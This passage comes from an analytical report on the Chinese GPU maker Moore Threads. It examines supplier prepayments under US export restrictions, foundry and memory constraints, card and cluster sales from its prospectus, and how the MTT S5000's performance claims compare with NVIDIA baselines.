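Chip manufacturing probably moved to this group. The fifth-largest supplier in 2024 received 43 million yuan, and the second to fifth sold servers, technical services, memory and circuit boards. Any foundry that Moore Threads paid directly must therefore have received less than 43 million yuan, a small fraction of L's earlier sales. Yet spending on tape-outs and technical services more than tripled that year. Moore Threads most likely bought the missing foundry work through S1 and S2, although the prospectus doesn't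 disclose where they obtained their goods.

Much of this could have innocent explanations. Moore Threads attributes the prepayments to strategic stockpiling, supply chain changes and business growth. CITIC adds that advance orders and partial prepayment are normal in the industry. In 2023, the S1 group sold servers and network equipment to Moore Threads, so some of the later increase may reflect its move into selling whole clusters. Another related company, controlled by a relative of one of Moore Threads' core engineers, supplied technical services and accounted for about four percentage points of the 2024 share.

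CITIC also concluded that Moore Threads had no related-party dealings that were clearly unfair or seriously compromised its independence. However, CITIC was the sponsor and lead underwriter of the share sale, so it had an interest in the sale going ahead.

By mid-2025, Moore Threads' prepayments were 3.6 times as large as all its purchases in the previous six months, which is hard to explain by growth alone. The company may have been reserving scarce manufacturing capacity or stockpiling in case of further restrictions. Either would be a reasonable response to the Entity Listing, but prepaying so much leaves the company exposed if S2 fails to deliver.

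Most of this money was probably for chips newer than the S4000's. Spending on Quyuan fell to 59 million yuan in 2024, while spending on Pinghu, the architecture used in the S5000, reached 513 million. With foreign foundries barred from supplying the company and L apparently no longer a supplier, a Chinese foundry most likely made the S5000's chip, perhaps through S2. This inference is based on the purchasing pattern and the law, neither of which establishes the foundry's name or the process.

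### Later rules and the shortage of Chinese capacity

In November 2024, the Financial Times and Reuters reported that TSMC was halting production of AI chips at 7 nm and below for Chinese customers. A chip made by TSMC had recently been found in a Huawei AI processor. In January 2025, the Commerce Department told foundries to presume that any logic chip made at 16 nm or below was a restricted AI chip. A foundry could overcome the presumption if the chip's designer had US approval, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirmed that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

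Neither change had much direct effect on Moore Threads, because the Entity Listing already barred it from using TSMC without a license. The indirect effects were probably larger, because the new rules made it harder to obtain chips through an unlisted designer and pushed other Chinese AI companies toward the domestic foundries that Moore Threads needed.

Those foundries already had little advanced capacity. SMIC makes 7 nm-class chips without extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns in a single exposure, because the Netherlands has not allowed ASML to sell the necessary machines to China. SMIC uses older machines and exposes the finest layers several times, which slows production and makes defects more likely. Moore Threads also competes with Huawei for the output. Capacity on older processes such as 14 nm is easier to obtain in China, but the same GPU would be larger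 and use more power. A foundry with more orders than it can fill can also demand payment in advance, which may explain some of Moore Threads' prepayments.

### Why GDDR6 helped

The S4000 avoided another bottleneck by using GDDR6 instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the A100 uses. HBM connects to the processor through a finely wired base, so it needs specialized packaging as well as scarce memory chips. Almost all HBM comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and in December 2024 the United States restricted HBM exports to all of China. GDDR6 comes mainly from the same three companies, but card makers can solder it onto the circuit board around the GPU.

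The S4000's 48 GB of memory requires 24 of the usual 2 GB chips. Each chip normally has a 32-bit connection, so 12 would fill the card's 384-bit bus, and the card presumably puts two on each connection. A 1,000-card cluster therefore needs 24,000 memory chips, a small order by gaming-market standards.

Choosing GDDR6 did not exempt Moore Threads from the Entity Listing's restrictions. Micron is American, and the foreign direct product rule can also cover memory made in South Korea with US technology. The company could still buy memory, and it reports 46 million yuan of purchases from its main memory supplier in 2024, but it does not specify the type of memory or the manufacturer.

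## Sales, users and the successor, the MTT S5000

Moore Threads had probably sold about 7,000 S4000s by mid-2025, too few to fill even one of the 10,000-card clusters it was promoting in July 2024. Its sales have since moved largely to the S5000, which does AI arithmetic about five times as fast.

### Units, prices and revenue

In its prospectus, Moore Threads reports sales by product type, not by chip. The AI category contains only the S4000, the S5000, and the servers and clusters that use them. It had no revenue until 2024, when it became the company's main business. The prices in the table exclude value-added tax.

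| | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI cards sold separately | 2,058 | 1,695 |
| Average price per card (yuan) | 60,212 | 57,954 |
| AI servers sold | 52 | 21 |
| Average price per server (yuan) | 544,062 | 576,481 |
| AI clusters sold | 3 | 5 |
| Average price per cluster (million yuan) | 61 | 111 |
| Revenue from AI products (million yuan) | 336 | 665 |
| Company revenue (million yuan) | 438 | 702 |

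Moore Threads' revenue in 2023 was 124 million yuan, nearly all from graphics products. Caixin Global's *Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads gets fast track approval* (2025) reports that AI clusters made up over 42% of 2024 revenue. With separate cards and servers included, the AI share was about 77%.

The card prices are probably for the S4000, because the average would have risen in 2025 if many of the cards had been S5000s. A card cost about 60,000 yuan ($8,400) when sold individually, or 68,000 yuan if the price of a server is divided by its eight cards. At the server rate, the 183 million yuan that customers spent on clusters in 2024 would have bought about 2,700 cards. Including cards sold individually or in servers, the total for that year is about 5,200. Adding the same two categories for the first half of 2025 raises the total to about 7,000. If the five clusters sold then also used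 S4000s, the total would be about 15,000, but they more likely used S5000s.

Moore Threads sold the cards at a gross margin of 91% in 2024, when each cost it about 5,600 yuan. The company had already written down some of its inventory, which lowers the recorded cost of later sales, but this effect was too small in 2025 to explain the margin, which was still 91%.

But gross margin excludes development costs. If the 2025 clusters used S5000s, S4000 products had earned a gross profit of about 340 million yuan by mid-2025, less than half of the roughly 760 million yuan Moore Threads had spent developing Quyuan.

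### A few large customers

The five largest customers accounted for 90% of core revenue in 2022 and at least 97% in every later period. Moore Threads identifies most of the large AI buyers only by code. In 2024, "Customer C" bought 165 million yuan of AI clusters. "Customer J", a distributor, bought 154 million yuan of AI cards, clusters and graphics cards. Beijing Zhinengxin Technology, one of the few named buyers, spent 27.5 million yuan on AI servers, enough for about 50 of the 52 sold that year.

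Distributors accounted for 59% of core revenue in 2024. They buy the products outright, so even a full customer list would not show who used the cards. Baidu is a named customer, but it bought a 45-million-yuan graphics cluster in 2023, before Moore Threads had any AI revenue.

The accounts also suggest that the first S4000 clusters shipped around the time of the card's launch. At the end of 2023, Moore Threads had 58 million yuan of goods that it had shipped but not yet counted as sold. For comparison, all three 2024 clusters together cost 71 million yuan to supply. Core revenue was 204 million yuan in the first quarter of 2024, then fell to 3 million in the second. Customer C's clusters probably accounted for most of the first-quarter revenue, since Customer J placed its first orders in the second half of the year. If so, Moore Threads had many working cards at launch, presumably with chips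 made before the Entity Listing.

"Company B" bought 217 million yuan of AI clusters and cards from Moore Threads in the first half of 2025. "Company B1" had sold Moore Threads 296 million yuan of servers and network equipment in 2024, and the two appear to belong to the same group, judging by their code names. A server maker could have good reasons to be both customer and supplier, but its purchases are weaker evidence of demand than those of a company that trains its own models.

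### Clusters announced and clusters delivered

Moore Threads' sales were too low for it to have delivered a 10,000-card S4000 cluster by mid-2025, unless the buyer got a very large discount. At 68,000 yuan per card, such a cluster would cost 680 million yuan, more than the company's 2024 revenue and more than the combined price of the five clusters it sold in the first half of 2025. The average cluster sold in 2024 cost about as much as 900 cards installed in servers, which is consistent with the standard thousand-card KUAE design.

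At least one large order seems to have fallen through. Moore Threads received a 100-million-yuan deposit from a prospective customer in 2023 and returned it in 2024. At the server rate, the deposit alone would have paid for almost 1,500 cards. Moore Threads doesn't explain the refund, and the customer may have wanted a different product.

Clusters accounted for all of the company's growth in early 2025. Cluster revenue was 372 million yuan higher in the first half of 2025 than in all of 2024, while total revenue was 263 million yuan higher. One buyer, "Customer R", spent 397 million yuan on clusters.

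Most or all of these clusters probably used the S5000, although this can't be confirmed from the sales tables. Moore Threads introduced the S5000-based KUAE2 at the end of 2024, and the average price of a cluster then nearly doubled. The company had also bought 43 million yuan of universal baseboards (UBBs) in 2024, which hold modules like the S5000, whereas the S4000 plugs into an ordinary slot. S5000 clusters brought in at most about 555 million yuan in the first half of 2025, or 79% of company revenue.

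### What changed in the S5000

The S5000 uses the PH100 chip, from the Pinghu generation. Pinghu has the same 8,192 ordinary cores and 512 texture units as Quyuan, but it has four times as many tensor cores and a maximum clock speed of 2.0 GHz, up from 1.6 GHz. Moore Threads therefore put most of the improvement into AI rather than graphics.

| | MTT S4000 | MTT S5000 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | PCIe card | OAM module |
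| Tensor cores | 128 | 512 |
| FP32 (TFLOPS) | 25 | 32 |
| FP16 (TFLOPS) | 98 | About 510 (calculated) |
| FP8 (TFLOPS) | Not supported | About 1,000 |
| Memory | 48 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.77 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s |
| Link between cards | 240 GB/s | 784 GB/s |

Moore Threads' 2025 annual report (*2025年年度报告*) rates the S5000 at up to 1,000 TFLOPS of "AI" arithmetic without giving the number format, which is almost certainly FP8. The chip's FP32 rating implies a clock speed of about 1.95 GHz. At that speed, if each tensor core does 512 FP16 operations per cycle, as on the S4000, the chip reaches about 510 TFLOPS in FP16 and twice that in FP8.

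The annual report also gives the memory size and the bandwidth, which Moore Threads had withheld from its prospectus five months earlier. An article on the technology site 快科技, *摩尔线程：20000卡全功能GPU产品已完成交付并集群点亮* (2026), gives the same memory figures and a link speed of 784 GB/s, which Moore Threads rounds to 800.

OAM is an open standard for accelerator modules that mount flat on a shared baseboard. Eight S5000s fit on one board and communicate over MTLink. Moore Threads' *MTT S5000* product page lists air-cooled and liquid-cooled versions.

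The S5000's larger memory lets fewer cards hold a model in training. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model needs at least 14 S5000s, compared with 24 S4000s. Native FP8 doubles the tensor cores' peak rate compared with FP16, and Moore Threads claims that it makes training more than 30% faster. Training normally speeds up by less than the peak rate does, because some calculations still need more precision and communication takes time. If FP8 halved the time of the operations that used it, a 30% gain would mean that those operations had taken 46% of the original running time.

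The S5000 has roughly twice the S4000's memory bandwidth and five times its FP16 rate. Its bandwidth limits it to about 62 tokens per second when generating text for one user with a 13-billion-parameter model in FP16, compared with 30 for the S4000, 77 for the A100 and 154 for the H20.

### Which "flagship" Moore Threads means

On its product page, Moore Threads compares the S5000 with "leading international flagship" products without naming them. A footnote lists FP16 rates and memory bandwidths for three baselines, figures that match NVIDIA's H100, H20 and A100. The H100's FP16 rate is nearly seven times the H20's, so how impressive a result is can depend on which baseline was used.

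The hardware ratings are a good indication of which product each claim refers to. These matches are inferences, and they depend on Moore Threads having run both products competently.

| Claim for the S5000 | Likely baseline | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Over 74% of the flagship's speed in common training tasks | H100 | The speed implied for the flagship is above the FP16 peaks of the A100 and H20 |
| 2.5 times the prefill speed | H20 | The S5000's FP16 peak is about 3.5 times the H20's but only half the H100's |
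| 1.7 times the speed in the SPONGE molecular simulator | A100 | The S5000's FP32 peak is 1.6 times the A100's and below the H100's |
| Loss within 0.6% over 30,000 training steps | Unclear | Loss doesn't depend on the speed of the hardware |

During prefill, a model processes the user's prompt. It can process all the prompt's tokens together, reading each weight once for many tokens, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. This suits the S5000 but not the H20, whose main weakness is arithmetic speed. The A100 could also be the baseline if the S5000 ran in FP8 and the A100, which lacks FP8, ran in FP16.

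Moore Threads measured the S5000's 2.5-times advantage in prefill with prompts of about 16,000 tokens. Bandwidth often limits the speed of generating the answer, and the H20 has 2.5 times the S5000's bandwidth, so it could be as far ahead in generation as it is behind in prefill. Customers who summarize long documents into short answers would benefit most from the S5000's faster prefill, while those who generate long answers from short prompts might prefer the H20.

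In molecular simulation, Moore Threads claims 1.7 times the speed of the A100, which is close to the ratio of their FP32 ratings. It also claims 8.1 times the flagship's speed in DSDP, a program that estimates how molecules fit together. No two of these products differ by nearly that much in peak FP32 performance, so software must account for much of the difference.

### Utilization, scaling and accuracy

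Moore Threads reports that the S5000 reaches a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) above 60% for Llama3-70B and above 40% for DeepSeek-236B. MFU measures a card against its own peak, so it needs no NVIDIA baseline, but the throughput it implies depends on which peak is used. For the S5000, 60% is about 306 TFLOPS at FP16 or 600 TFLOPS at FP8.

Moore Threads seems to have used the FP16 peak, judging by the claim that the S5000 reaches 74% of the flagship's training speed. If the S5000 sustained 306 TFLOPS, the flagship sustained about 415, or 42% of the H100's FP16 peak, which is believable for training. If the S5000 sustained 600 TFLOPS, the flagship must have sustained 811. D-Robotics measured only 691 on an H100 in FP16 matrix multiplication alone, so 811 would be realistic only if the H100 was also using FP8.

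This calculation assumes that the two claims describe similar runs. If it is right, and the S5000 did most of the work in FP8, its utilization was closer to 30%. The speed would still be impressive for the company, at about ten times the S4000's speed per card, using the earlier estimate of 30% utilization for the S4000.

DeepSeek-236B's lower utilization is unsurprising because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The cards spend more time exchanging tokens and multiply smaller matrices, which makes it harder to use their full computing capacity.

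The 95% scaling figure applies to growth from thousands of cards to 10,000. If the starting point was 1,000 cards, 10,000 would train 9.5 times as fast. Moore Threads also says in its annual report that the 10,000-card cluster is training effectively more than 90% of the time. At 60% utilization and 90% effective time, the cluster could train a 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens in about three and a half days. The same training would take 1,000 S4000s about 330 days.

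The loss comparison tests accuracy, not speed. Loss measures a model's prediction error, and faulty hardware or software can make it deviate from its expected values over thousands of steps. Moore Threads trained DeepSeek-236B on 10,000 S5000s and found a 0.6% difference in loss from a cluster of flagship cards over the first 30,000 steps. It also reports better scores on later tests of the model's abilities.

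This is fairly good evidence that the S5000 trains large models correctly. A second run on the flagship cluster would strengthen it, because two runs on identical hardware can differ slightly. The company doesn't say which cluster had the lower loss. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so a lasting 0.6% disadvantage could take considerable extra computing to make up.

### Speed when serving many users

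Moore Threads reports that in its serving tests, each S5000 processed at least 4,000 prompt tokens or generated at least 1,000 output tokens per second using software from the AI company SiliconFlow. The tests ran in FP8 on six eight-card servers, two for prefill and four for generation.

The S5000's test conditions allow an average wait of up to four seconds for the first token, although the company describes its responses as having "near-zero latency". Each later token can take up to a tenth of a second. At that limit, each card's 1,000 tokens per second are split among about 100 users, who get 10 tokens per second each. This is useful for a busy chatbot, but a programmer waiting for a long piece of code might find it slow.

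SiliconFlow's involvement makes this a more practical test than a peak rating, but the published results come from Moore Threads. The company also says the S5000 generates video at 64% to 79% of a flagship's speed, a more modest claim than its prefill result.

### Deliveries in 2025 and 2026

Moore Threads' revenue reached 1,505 million yuan in 2025, more than three times the 2024 figure. Quarterly revenue remained very uneven, falling to 83 million yuan in the third quarter and rising to 721 million in the fourth. The company still lost about 1 billion yuan over the year, as research and development alone cost 1.3 billion.

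In the largest known delivery, in 2026, Moore Threads supplied 20,000 S5000s for a single cluster, according to a company filing reported by 快科技 on 6 December. That is nearly three times the estimated number of S4000s sold by mid-2025. The customer, unnamed in the reported filing, had installed and powered on all of the S5000s and planned to use them mainly to train large models.

The delivery is strong evidence that Moore Threads can supply the S5000 in large numbers despite being on the US Entity List. It is weaker evidence of performance, because powering on 20,000 cards is much easier than keeping them working together for weeks. The company has not yet reported a training run on the cluster.

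Moore Threads still listed the S4000 among its data-center cards in April 2026, and the company's blog published advice on programming it that year. The company's MUSA software lets the same source code run on different generations of its GPUs. Moore Threads has also announced a chip called Huashan for future AI training and inference, based on Huagang, the architecture that follows Pinghu.
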